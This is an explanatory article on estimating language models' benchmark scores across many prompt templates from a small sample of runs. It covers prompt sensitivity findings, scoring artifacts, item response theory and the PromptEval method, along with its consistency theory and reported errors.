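# Estimating language model behavior across many prompt templates from a small sample of evaluations

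## What is being estimated, and why not run every template?

When researchers test a large language model on a benchmark, they put each question into a fixed prompt template, which may include an instruction, a label such as "Question:", or a request to answer with a single letter. Most benchmarks come with one template, which is used for every model. Other templates with the same meaning often produce different scores, so many evaluators would like to see a model's score under dozens or hundreds of them. Running every template on every question is expensive, but statistical methods from educational testing and matrix completion can estimate the full set of scores from a few percent of the runs.

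A handful of terms is enough to state the problem. A template is a fixed wording or format with a gap in it, and an item is the test question or request that the evaluator puts in the gap. LMENTRY, a benchmark of very simple language exercises, has a task in which the model must produce a word that lacks a given letter. One template for it asks for a word that does not contain the letter, and the items are the letters. Pairing one template with one item makes a cell, which holds the scored result of that run: 1 if the model's word really lacks the letter, 0 if not. The grid is the table of all cells for one model, with a row for each template and a column for each item. A corner of such a grid, with made-up results, might look like this:

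| Template | "e" | "a" | "t" | "s" | Template score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a word that does not contain the letter … | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Write a word that does not have the letter … | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Write a word that lacks the letter … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

The score of template i is its average result over all J items, Sᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ, where Yᵢⱼ is the result of template i on item j.

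Real gaps between templates can be as wide as the invented ones. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found that Falcon-7B, a small open model, scored 81% on this task when the template used "contain" and 19% when it used "have". For Flan-T5-XXL, another open model, almost the same change of verb raised the score from 62% to 88%.

Accuracy of this kind measures a capability, what a model can do. The same grid can also measure a propensity, what a model tends to do. In a refusal test, for example, the items are requests, a 1 means the model refused, and the template score is a refusal rate.

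### Which summary of the template scores?

An evaluator with scores for a hundred templates usually wants to summarize them with one or two numbers, and the right choice depends on how the summary will be used. The mean is the expected accuracy of a template drawn at random from the pool. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers reporting on a new model, because no single template can change it much. They recommend the maximum to a company that will build one fixed template into a product and has the resources to search for a good one. The top template's score is partly due to luck, so they also advise testing that template again on new items.

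These two summaries can differ widely for the same model. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum, at 74%, but their means were 17% and 15%. Someone who typed the first prompt that came to mind would probably have thought them useless, even though the right wording would have made them look like the best models in the study.

A quantile is the value at or below which a given share of the template scores lies. With 100 templates, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest score. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, which presents the PromptEval estimation method, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5% quantile as what a user without that skill might get.

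The gap between the best and worst template scores, often called the spread, is a measure of how wrong a single-template score could be. It is the easiest summary to understand, but comparing it across studies can be slightly misleading. Adding templates can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over 5 templates is not the same quantity as a spread over 300.

All of these numbers describe a particular pool of templates. If half the pool is wordings that nobody would type, the 5% quantile does not describe any real user's experience. Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the pool, and no estimation method can correct for a bad choice.

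### How much do templates matter?

The first large measurements date from 2023 and early 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt's formatting: the separator after a label, capitalization, spacing, and option numbering. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with the open model LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

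Formatting could also change which of two models scored higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B and found that when one model led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least as much under another format about 14% of the time.

Mizrahi and colleagues ran a similar but larger study with paraphrases, covering 20 models, 39 tasks, and about 6.5 million scored runs. For each task they computed Kendall's W, which equals 1 when every template ranks the models in the same order and falls toward 0 as the rankings agree less. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard, a set of more difficult reasoning problems. For 15 of these 25 tasks, they found two templates that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. They scored each template on only 100 items, so sampling noise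 may explain some of the ranking changes among closely matched models, but it is too small to explain a change from 81% to 19%.

The spread across templates shrinks when scores are averaged over many subjects. Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models under 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects and about 14,000 questions. A model's spread was typically around 10 points within a single subject, but fairly small for its average score over all subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average under every template. Evidently, a template that lowers a model's score in one subject raises it in another.

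### Is it the model or the scorer?

Much of this evidence is open to a serious objection, because many of the programs that mark answers right or wrong are crude. If a template leads the model to write "The answer is Paris" when the program expects "B", the cell gets a 0 even if option B is Paris, and the template looks bad.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the measured sensitivity to templates comes from the scoring method. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and scored the answers both with the usual mechanical rules and with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, switching to the model judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's template scores from 28 points to half a point. The average rank correlation between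 templates, over the four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the mechanical scorer already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed and sensitivity was low under both. The largest numbers from the early studies deserve some suspicion, because those studies relied on the kinds of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the answer options, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching on the BIG-bench tasks.

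The 2026 audits suggest that the objection is right about a good deal of the effect and wrong about the rest. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, put ten small open models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, through five benchmarks under five prompt variants, with 500 items for each combination. One variant asked the model to reason before answering, while the scorer went on reading only the first character of the output. On ARC-Challenge, average accuracy across five of the models fell from about 80% to 14%. Forcing the models to add a final letter after the same reasoning brought it back to 81%. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore left that variant out of their spreads, which cover the other four:

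| Benchmark | Smallest spread | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 2.8 | 28.3 | 91.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.8 | 18.9 | 53.8 |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 23.6 | 46.0 | 75.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4.6 | 9.8 | 56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 1.4 | 10.8 | 26.0 |

The spreads are in accuracy points, across the ten models. They are large and did not shrink reliably with model size. The correlation between size and spread ran from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark. But one of the four variants contained three worked examples, so part of the spread is the benefit of examples. The 91.6 on SST-2 looks like a scorer failing to find the answer, and can hardly be a loss of ability. The task has two answers, so guessing gives about 50%, while a spread that wide requires a worst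 score below 9%. The model is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which tends to reason at length before it answers.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, October 2026) separates the causes more cleanly. It compared six open models in five domains under five wordings, and measured how much the accuracy gap between two models changed with the wording. On questions about graphs, reading the answer from a marked answer line instead of the first word of output cut the median change from 25 points to 5. On questions about molecules and music, it made almost no difference. When the models could call a program that could answer the molecule questions outright, the gap still changed by a median of 17 points, compared with 2 points when the program's report was already in the prompt. For several models, the wording affected whether the model called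 the program at all, which better scoring cannot fix.

Even with better scoring, changing the template can change which questions a model gets right while barely changing its overall score. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and on 27% of the questions at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct. The template scores barely moved because gains and losses cancelled. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern with 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy over paraphrases usually stayed within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording and never differed by more than 7.3 points. But in the worst case, 47.55% of the questions were marked correct for some paraphrases and incorrect for others. When Qwen-3 1.7B was tested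 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a majority vote over paraphrases gave exactly the same accuracy as the original wording, but the verdict changed on 23% of the questions.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, report a similar result for 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. Between 15% and 30% of questions drew more than one answer across six phrasings, and accuracy mostly fell, but the ranking of the models hardly changed (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was above 0.9 on every benchmark). This conflicts less with Mizrahi and colleagues than it seems to, partly because the models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and most were too far apart for rewording to change their order. Lunardi and colleagues, like Faghih and colleagues, also reworded each question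 separately instead of applying one template across a whole row of the grid. The effects of separate rewordings tend to average out, whereas a bad template can lower accuracy on every item.

An evaluator should fix the scorer first, and then expect scores to differ between templates by anywhere from about one point to tens of points, depending on the model and the task. The size of the difference is hard to know without measuring it, and hard to infer from another model's results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the same template was best across models for only about 30% of datasets, and the same template was worst for about 43%.

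### The cost of the full grid

A modest evaluation with 100 templates and 500 items has a grid of 50,000 cells per model. MMLU with 100 templates has about 1.4 million. An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 cells could run 2% of the smaller grid.

With 1,000 evaluations, we could run two templates on all 500 items. That would give us the exact scores of those two templates but no information about the other 98. The obvious alternative is to run each template on 10 items and take the plain average of its results.

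Those averages are extremely noisy. If a template's true score is 70%, the standard error of an average over 10 randomly chosen items is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14.5 points. Suppose the true template scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is in the range that the better-scored studies find. The plain averages would then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 14.5²), or about 15 points, and nearly all of that variation would come from the random choice of items rather than real differences between templates.

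This noise distorts the summaries that evaluators care about. If the true scores follow a bell curve around 70%, with a 5% quantile of about 65%, the best and worst of 100 templates lie about 15 points apart. But when each score is a plain average of 10 cells, two or three templates will typically score 100% and four or five will score 40% or less, so the estimated 5% quantile is 40% or 50% and the estimated spread is 60 points or more. Plain averages are also unreliable for picking the better of two templates. If one is truly 3 points ahead, it comes out ahead only slightly more often than by chance. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) studies this kind of reordering by evaluation noise.

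The standard error falls slowly as more cells are evaluated. Bringing it down to 3 points, the size of the real differences, would take about 160 cells per template, close to a third of the grid.

Simple averaging is enough for an evaluator who only wants the mean. The average pools all 1,000 cells, so its standard error is only about 1.5 points. Mizrahi and colleagues did roughly this for OpenAI's models, which were too expensive to evaluate in full. They drew a random paraphrase for each item and averaged the results. Estimating the quantiles, the spread and the individual template scores requires a more sophisticated method.

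The plain average doesn't account for which items each template was run on. If one template drew ten easy questions and another drew ten hard ones, the difference in difficulty looks like a difference between templates. The other results in the grid help show which items are hard. With 1,000 cells over 500 items, each item has been run under two templates on average. If both runs failed, a third failure on that item is only weak evidence against the template that produced it. An estimate for one template can therefore use results from other templates run on the same items. Measured features of the templates can also help. If templates with a colon tend to do well, that is some evidence that a template with a colon will do well too, even if it has only 10 cells of its own.

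A template's effect and an item's difficulty cannot simply be added as probabilities, because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. A template that adds 9 points to an item with a 70% chance of success cannot add 9 points to one at 98%. Researchers usually add them as log-odds instead. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they can take any value. A 70% chance has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts log-odds back into a probability. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 70% chance to about 79%, but a 98% chance to only 98.8%.

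## How does item response theory fill in the missing cells?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. Each model gives the chance that a person will answer a question correctly, based on one number describing the person and one or more describing the question. Testing agencies need these models when students take different versions of an exam, because 70% on a hard version may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. An evaluator who has run each template on a different handful of items has the same problem.

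PromptEval, the method of Polo and colleagues, treats the templates as the students. Every row of the grid uses the same language model, so the number that would normally describe a student's ability instead describes how well the model does with a particular template. PromptEval estimates these numbers from the cells the evaluator has run, predicts the remaining cells, and averages each row.

### The Rasch model

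The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest IRT model in 1960. It has one number for each template, its level θᵢ, and one number for each item, its difficulty βⱼ. The chance of success in a cell is the logistic function of the difference:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

For a template with θ = 1 and an item with β = −0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the chance of success is 0.82. For the same template and a harder item with β = 2, the difference is −1 and the chance drops to 0.27.

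A slightly worse template, with θ = 0.5, would have chances of 0.73 and 0.18 on these two items. Its log-odds are 0.5 lower on every item, so the Rasch model cannot represent interactions, in which a template makes some items easier and others harder.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between levels and difficulties, so adding 1 to every θ and every β changes none of the probabilities. The evaluator therefore has to fix the zero point, for example by requiring the levels to sum to zero. The model also treats the results in different cells as independent, given the levels and difficulties.

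### Fitting the model to the observed cells

The evaluator has the results of, say, 1,000 cells and has to work back to the levels and difficulties. PromptEval does this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed results as probable as possible. In practice, it maximizes the sum

Σ [Yᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + (1 − Yᵢⱼ) ln(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

over the observed cells, where pᵢⱼ is the model's chance of success. Each success adds ln p, which is close to 0 if the model gave that cell a high chance and very negative if it gave it a low one. Failures work the same way with 1 − p.

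This is ordinary logistic regression. Each observed cell is one data point, with one input for every template and every item. The inputs for the cell's own template and item are 1 and all the others are 0, which is called one-hot encoding. Polo and colleagues fitted fewer than 2,000 cells at a time, which took a few seconds on a laptop, so the fitting takes almost no computation compared with running the language model. When a scorer gives partial credit, they suggest converting the scores to 0 or 1 with a cutoff that keeps the average about the same.

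At the maximum, the predicted number of successes in each template's observed cells equals the actual number. This corrects for an easy or hard draw of items. Suppose templates A and B both succeed on 7 of their 10 items, but A's items all have β = −1 and B's all have β = 1. The predicted chance in each cell must then be 0.7, so θ − β must be about 0.85, which puts A's level at −0.15 and B's at 1.85. On an item with β = 0, the predicted chance is 46% for A and 86% for B, although both have a plain average of 70%.

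But correcting for difficulty removes only part of the noise. For a template with ten cells, each with a 70% chance of success, the standard error of θ would be 1/√(10 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.69, even if the evaluator knew every difficulty exactly. If the true template scores have a standard deviation of 3 points around 70%, the true values of θ have a standard deviation of only about 0.14, so an estimate of θ from the template's own ten cells is still mostly noise.

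### Why features of the templates help

With 100 templates and 500 items, the Rasch model has 599 free parameters, and the evaluator has only 1,000 results. Polo and colleagues reduce the number by replacing the separate template levels with a formula:

θᵢ = ψ₁xᵢ₁ + ψ₂xᵢ₂ + …

The x's are covariates (measured features of template i), and the ψ's are weights that all templates share. Psychometricians call this the linear logistic test model and have long used it to break down the difficulty of exam questions by the mental steps they require.

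The benefit comes from pooling cells across templates. Suppose half of the templates contain a colon. If we compare two individual templates with ten cells each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 20 points. If we compare all the templates with a colon to all those without one, each side has 500 cells, and the standard error is about 3 points.

Polo and colleagues tried three kinds of covariates. The most general is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. They embedded each template with an existing model and compressed the list to 25 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the templates differ most. That leaves 25 weights to estimate, with about 40 cells for each, instead of 100 levels with ten cells each.

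They also tried simple formatting features, such as the number of line breaks, colons, dashes, quotation marks, capitalized words and spaces. They had generated the MMLU templates by swapping separators and spacing, so these features took no extra work to get.

For the third kind of embedding, they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the results of individual cells, using the complete grids of half of the language models in the study. They then used its embeddings for the other half. The training data for MMLU contained about 1.1 million combinations of template and item. Training took 70 hours on several GPUs, plus about 350 hours to search for good settings. This much computation can only be worthwhile for someone who will use the same pool of templates on many models.

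Covariates can't separate templates that have the same measured features. Two templates that differ only in whether they use "contain" or "have" contain the same number of colons, line breaks and spaces, so a version of PromptEval that uses formatting features must give them the same level, even though that change of verb had a large effect on Falcon-7B. Their embeddings do differ, but the 25 numbers in each may have little to do with why one verb works better than the other.

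Each item has its own difficulty parameter in all of these versions. Polo and colleagues also tried item embeddings, but saw no improvement in preliminary tests. The estimate of each of the 500 difficulties therefore depends on the few observed cells in that item's column.

### Which cells to run

PromptEval spreads the budget evenly over both templates and items. Polo and colleagues call this two-way balanced sampling:

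1. Pick a template at random from those with the fewest cells so far.
2. Look at the items that this template doesn't have yet. Pick one at random from those with the fewest cells so far.
3. Add that cell to the list, and repeat until the budget is used up.

With three templates and four items, the first three cells would each use a different template and a different item, and the fourth would use the remaining item. The procedure doesn't depend on the results, so the evaluator can choose all the cells to evaluate before running any of them.

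Balanced sampling gives every template ten cells and nearly every item two. Drawing 1,000 of the 50,000 cells completely at random would also give each template ten cells on average, but two or three of the 100 templates would typically get four or fewer, and about as many would get 17 or more. Around 66 of the 500 items would get no cells, and another 135 or so would get exactly one. Those single cells would be no use for comparing templates, because a lone failure could be due to either a bad template or a hard item.

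### From cells to template scores

After the fit, every cell that the evaluator hasn't run has a predicted probability of success. PromptEval keeps the actual results where they exist and uses the predictions everywhere else. If λᵢ is the share of items that template i has been through, the estimated score is

Ŝᵢ = λᵢ × (average of the observed results) + (1 − λᵢ) × (average of the predicted probabilities)

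Suppose a template succeeded on 8 of its 10 observed items, and the average prediction for the other 490 is 0.70. Its estimated score is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.702, whereas the plain average of the observed items is 0.80.

The ten real results get a weight of only 2% because they make up 2% of the row. They also influence the other 98% through the estimated level and difficulties.

If Ŝᵢ used the true parameters instead of estimated ones, it would have the lowest possible mean squared error. It would still not be exact, because the score depends on the actual outcomes of the other 490 cells. If each has a 70% chance of success, random variation in those outcomes typically moves the score by about 2 points.

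Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) developed the estimator before PromptEval, in *tinyBenchmarks*, to predict a new language model's benchmark score from a small number of items. They called it performance-IRT, or p-IRT. The rows of their table were language models, and for one set of benchmarks they had public results for 395 of them. They estimated the item parameters from three quarters of these models, using a richer IRT model than Rasch's. For each remaining model, they only had to estimate its abilities. Their best version predicted a model's accuracy on MMLU from 100 carefully chosen questions out of 14,000, with an average error of about 2 points. They also tried the approach on 15 instruction templates with eight LLaMA models, and found it promising enough to suggest as an extension.

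Some later papers use the version with models as rows. *LiveXiv* (2024) applies it to a benchmark built from new scientific papers, so that the benchmark's maintainers don't have to rerun every model after each update. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) includes a Rasch version as a baseline. This baseline matched or beat the simple average of the sampled scores on legal, medical and mathematical questions, but did much worse than all the other methods on the translation benchmark WMT-14.

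Estimating an item's difficulty is harder in PromptEval than it was in tinyBenchmarks, where Maia Polo and colleagues could use the results of about 300 earlier models. In our example, PromptEval has to estimate it from two cells.

PromptEval also lacks a safeguard that tinyBenchmarks had. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that a wrong IRT model biases the estimates, and that more results don't remove the bias. They therefore mixed p-IRT with the plain average, giving the plain average a weight of b²/(v + b²), where b is the bias of p-IRT and v is the variance of the plain average. With a bias of 3 points and a true score of 70%, the plain average would get 4% of the weight with 10 items and 68% with 500. They estimated the bias by testing p-IRT on models with complete results, but an evaluator with a sparse grid for one new model has no complete rows to test it on.

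### From template scores to quantiles

Once every template has an estimated score, the evaluator sorts them and reads off the quantiles, just as with a full grid.

The estimates can be more or less spread out than the true scores. Noise in the template levels spreads them out, as it does with plain averages. Covariates tend to bunch them together because they don't capture what is specific to each template.

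Suppose the true scores follow a bell curve around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the covariates account for half of the variance. Even with perfect weights, the predicted scores would have a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. The estimated 5% quantile would be 66.5% instead of the true 65.1%, but the median would still be about right. Polo and colleagues also found in their experiments that quantiles near the ends were harder to estimate than the median.

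### The consistency theorem

Polo and colleagues prove that PromptEval is consistent. As the numbers of templates and items grow, each estimated quantile converges in probability to the true quantile. The estimated distribution also converges to the true one in Wasserstein distance. To compute this distance here, we sort the true and estimated scores separately, pair them in order, and average the gaps.

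The theorem applies when the levels and difficulties are linear functions of covariates, and it has three conditions:

- The covariates stay within fixed bounds.
- Every template has the same number m of unrun items, and m grows fast enough that exp(δm) outgrows the number of templates for any positive δ. With 490 unrun items and 100 templates, this is hardly a restriction.
- The model is correct, and the estimated weights converge to the true ones.

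In their proof, Polo and colleagues split the error in a template score into the part caused by wrong parameters and the part caused by chance in the cells that weren't run. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so an error of 0.1 in θ − β changes a predicted probability by at most 0.025. If the largest errors in the levels and difficulties shrink to zero, the error caused by wrong parameters shrinks to zero for all templates at once.

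Hoeffding's inequality bounds the effect of luck. It limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. For I templates with m unrun items each, the chance that luck moves any score by more than ε is at most 2I exp(−2mε²). With 100 templates and 490 unrun items each, the chance that any score shifts by more than 10 points is at most about 1%. For shifts above 5 points, the formula gives a number greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing, but the bound goes to zero as the grid grows.

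The last step bounds the error in the quantiles. If every estimated score is within ε of the true one, the value at each position in the sorted list can't change much, and Polo and colleagues show that each quantile is off by at most 2ε. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how many cells are enough.

The third condition, that the model is correct, causes most of the difficulty. It is unlikely to hold exactly, since templates and items probably interact at least a little. This may not affect the scores much, because when the sampling is random, a template's fitted level roughly reflects its average effect over the items, and the score is also an average over the items. Predictions for individual cells can be much less accurate.

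### When every item has its own difficulty

The third condition also requires the estimated weights to converge to the true ones. This is a standard result for logistic regression with a fixed number of covariates. But in Polo and colleagues' experiments, every item has its own difficulty, so the number of parameters grows with the number of items. If each item has only two observed cells, adding more items never improves the estimate of any one difficulty.

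The errors in the estimated difficulties don't average out, so they distort the estimated template levels. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Scott problem, after a 1948 paper. The case of two cells per item is simple enough to work out.

Suppose an evaluator runs templates A and B on the same long list of items. The likelihood is highest when an item on which both succeed is infinitely easy and an item on which both fail is infinitely hard. The comparison between A and B therefore depends only on the items where one succeeded and the other failed.

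On items where exactly one of A and B succeeds, the best-fitting difficulty is halfway between their two levels, so the fitted chance that A succeeds is σ((θ_A − θ_B)/2). But the true chance that A succeeded, given that exactly one of them did, is σ(θ_A − θ_B). If A succeeds on 60% of these items, its true advantage is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, while maximum likelihood gives 0.81. As the number of items grows, the estimate converges to twice the true difference. The same doubling happens with 100 templates, and with covariates, as long as every item has two cells.

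The template scores are less affected than the levels. When both templates get the same result on an item, the fit treats that item as infinitely easy or hard, so it predicts no difference between the templates on it. When the true differences are small, this roughly cancels the doubling on the other items. The scores may therefore be usable even when the levels are wrong, but the theorem can't justify using them, because its third condition fails.

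Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the doubling by removing the item difficulties from the calculation. But it doesn't produce those difficulties, which PromptEval needs for its predictions. It also has numerical problems when many cells are missing, according to *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024).

A more basic problem is that maximum likelihood can also produce infinite difficulties. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix*, point out that it has no finite solution if all the observed results in any row or column are the same. With two observed cells per item and an average score of 70%, more than half of the items would have identical results. To avoid this problem, they suggest keeping the parameters within a fixed range.

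Another common remedy is to add a penalty for large parameters, which the Python package scikit-learn does by default for logistic regression. The penalty also pulls the template levels toward each other, which reduces noise but can hide real differences. Some remedy of this kind is necessary at the smallest budgets that Polo and colleagues tested, where 200 cells had to cover 100 MMLU templates. It may also explain much of why even the plain Rasch version did much better than simple averages in their experiments.

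Chen and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood recovers every level and difficulty in the Rasch model if the number of observed cells per row and per column grows fast enough, even if the observed share of the table shrinks toward zero. The evaluator doesn't have to choose the cells at random, but the parameters have to stay within fixed bounds and the columns need roughly similar numbers of observed cells.

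The observed cells must also connect the whole table. If an evaluator ran half of the templates on half of the items, and the remaining templates on the remaining items, they could not tell whether one group of templates was better or just had easier items. Balanced sampling makes such a split very unlikely.

The requirements on the number of cells are harder to meet. For a grid with more items than templates, three ratios have to grow without limit. The table shows their values for 100 templates and 500 items:

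| Ratio | 2 cells per item (1,000 in total) | 10 cells per item (5,000 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per item ÷ logarithm of the number of items | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| (Cells per item)² ÷ number of templates | 0.04 | 1 |
| Cells per item × cells per template ÷ number of items | 0.04 | 1 |

A theorem about infinitely large tables gives no exact cutoff for a finite one, but 1,000 cells are clearly far from meeting its conditions. Even 5,000 cells, a tenth of the grid, only bring two of the ratios up to 1.

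Where the conditions hold, this result fills the gap in the consistency theorem for the plain Rasch version. The proof for PromptEval only needs the largest error in any level or difficulty to go to zero, and Chen and colleagues prove that it does. Their theorem doesn't cover the versions that combine template covariates with a separate difficulty for each item. Those versions have fewer template parameters, but they still estimate each difficulty from its own column.

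In the same paper's simulations, with tables of 5,000 rows and 200 columns and half of the cells observed, each row parameter was estimated from 100 cells and still had a typical error of about 0.25. For a template that scores around 70%, this error amounts to about 5 points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues also show that, under stronger conditions, the errors follow a bell curve with a known width, so one can compute confidence intervals.

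Later work has relaxed the requirements. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves consistency when the chance of observing a cell is as low as a constant times log(r)/r, where r grows with the size of the table. The number of observed cells per row still has to grow, but only about as fast as log(r). In the paper's motivating example, 393,656 students answered on average only 2.6% of 10,000 questions, or about 260 each. That percentage is close to our grid's, but to get 260 cells per template on a benchmark with 500 items, an evaluator would have to run more than half of the grid.

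## How accurately do these estimates recover accuracy?

The consistency theorem gives no error sizes for a finite grid, so Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on grids that were already complete. They gave it a few hundred cells from each grid, hid the rest, and compared the estimated template scores with the true ones. They ran the MMLU grids themselves and took the others from Mizrahi and colleagues:

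| Benchmark | Open models | Tasks | Templates | Items per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 57 | 100 | about 246 on average |
| BIG-bench Hard | 11 | 15 | 136 to 188 | 100 |
| LMENTRY | 16 | 10 | 226 to 259 | 26 to 100 |

Each model had a separate grid for each task, and the budget was 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 cells per grid. Polo and colleagues ran every experiment five times, each with a new random draw of cells. On MMLU, this gave 4,275 estimates per budget for each version of PromptEval. The newest models were from 2024, and no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment on later ones.

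### What counts as an error?

The main measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average gap between the true and estimated scores when both are sorted. Each position in the sorted lists corresponds to a quantile, so the distance is the average error over all quantiles.

Suppose three templates have true scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, and their estimates are 72%, 58% and 75%. Sorted, the estimates are 58%, 72% and 75%, which differ from the sorted true scores by 2, 2 and 5 points, so the distance is the average, 3 points. But the estimates for the individual templates are wrong by 12, 12 and 5 points, and the first two templates are in the wrong order. A small distance means that the quantiles are about right, but the evaluator may still not know which templates are good.

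### The 2024 results

All versions of PromptEval had much smaller errors than the baseline, which averaged each template's observed cells. Polo and colleagues used the same balanced sampling for both. The versions with template covariates had the smallest errors, followed by the plain Rasch version.

The median was the easiest quantile to estimate. With covariates, PromptEval could often estimate it accurately from 200 cells, which is less than 1% of the grid for an MMLU subject of average size. The 5% and 95% quantiles usually needed more cells.

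As covariates, embeddings from an existing language model worked on all three benchmarks, while formatting features did poorly on LMENTRY, perhaps because they miss differences in wording such as "contain" and "have". Fine-tuned embeddings improved the estimates somewhat further, for example on MMLU's extreme quantiles at small budgets, but Polo and colleagues thought the gain was usually too small to make fine-tuning worthwhile.

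Errors were fairly even across tasks on BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY. On MMLU, they were larger for some subjects that have many more questions than the rest, and Polo and colleagues recommend a larger budget for those. When a subject has more than 200 items, a balanced sample of 200 cells includes each item at most once, so PromptEval can't compare any two templates on the same item.

Polo and colleagues plot these errors averaged over tasks, models and draws, with error bars showing how they differ between models. An evaluator with one model and one task gets a single draw, whose error could be much larger than the average.

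### How hard is the baseline to beat?

Plain averages are a very weak baseline at these budgets. With 200 cells and 100 templates, each template has two cells, so its plain average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On LMENTRY, 200 cells leave at least 26 templates with no cell.

A much simpler method would also beat this baseline. We could average all the observed cells and use that one number as the estimate for every template. Polo and colleagues didn't include this shared guess, but we can work out roughly how it would do. Take an MMLU subject with 246 items, an average score of 70%, and template scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, which gives a spread of about 10 points over 100 templates. The expected Wasserstein-1 distances, in points, are approximately:

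| Budget | Cells per template | Cells per item | Plain averages | Shared guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.8 | 28 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.6 | 17 | 2.4 |
| 800 | 8 | 3.3 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 6.5 | 8 | 1.8 |

The shared guess contains no information about differences between templates, yet its error at 200 cells is about a ninth of the baseline's. It would also estimate the median more accurately than the extremes. Its 5% quantile would be about 3 points too high even if its mean were exactly right. So on MMLU, a large improvement over plain averages and an accurate median are weak evidence that PromptEval captures any differences between templates. A heavily penalized Rasch fit would behave much like the shared guess.

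The advantage of the version with covariates over the plain Rasch version is better evidence, because both versions pool the cells. The results on LMENTRY are also better evidence, because template scores there can differ by tens of points and a single guess for all of them would be far off.

Polo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a fifth of the templates, which left 20 on MMLU. PromptEval still beat plain averages, but by less. We should expect most of this narrowing because plain averages improve when each template gets more results. With 20 templates, 200 cells give each template ten results instead of two, and under the same assumptions the error of plain averages falls from 28 points to about 10. PromptEval is most useful when there are many templates and each one gets very few cells.

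### What does "two single-prompt evaluations" mean?

Polo and colleagues write that PromptEval needs the equivalent of "two single-prompt evaluations" on MMLU. A single-prompt evaluation runs one template on every item, which takes about 14,000 cells for all of MMLU. Two take about 28,000 cells, or 2% of the full grid of 1.4 million, and PromptEval spreads those cells over all 100 templates. In their conclusion, Polo and colleagues say that accurate estimates require two to four such evaluations.

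This is far fewer evaluations than the full grid requires, but two to four times as many as running the benchmark once with its standard template.

The size of a single-prompt evaluation also depends on the length of the benchmark. On MMLU, 28,000 cells come to about 490 per subject. A budget of 200 cells equals two single-prompt evaluations on a BIG-bench Hard task with 100 items, and almost eight on an LMENTRY task with 26. An evaluator with few items should therefore plan for a few hundred cells rather than assume that twice the number of items will be enough.

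### Choosing the best template

PromptEval can also help find the best template in a fixed pool. In each round, the evaluator runs some cells, estimates the template scores, and drops the templates with the lowest estimates, so that the remaining evaluations go to the more promising ones.

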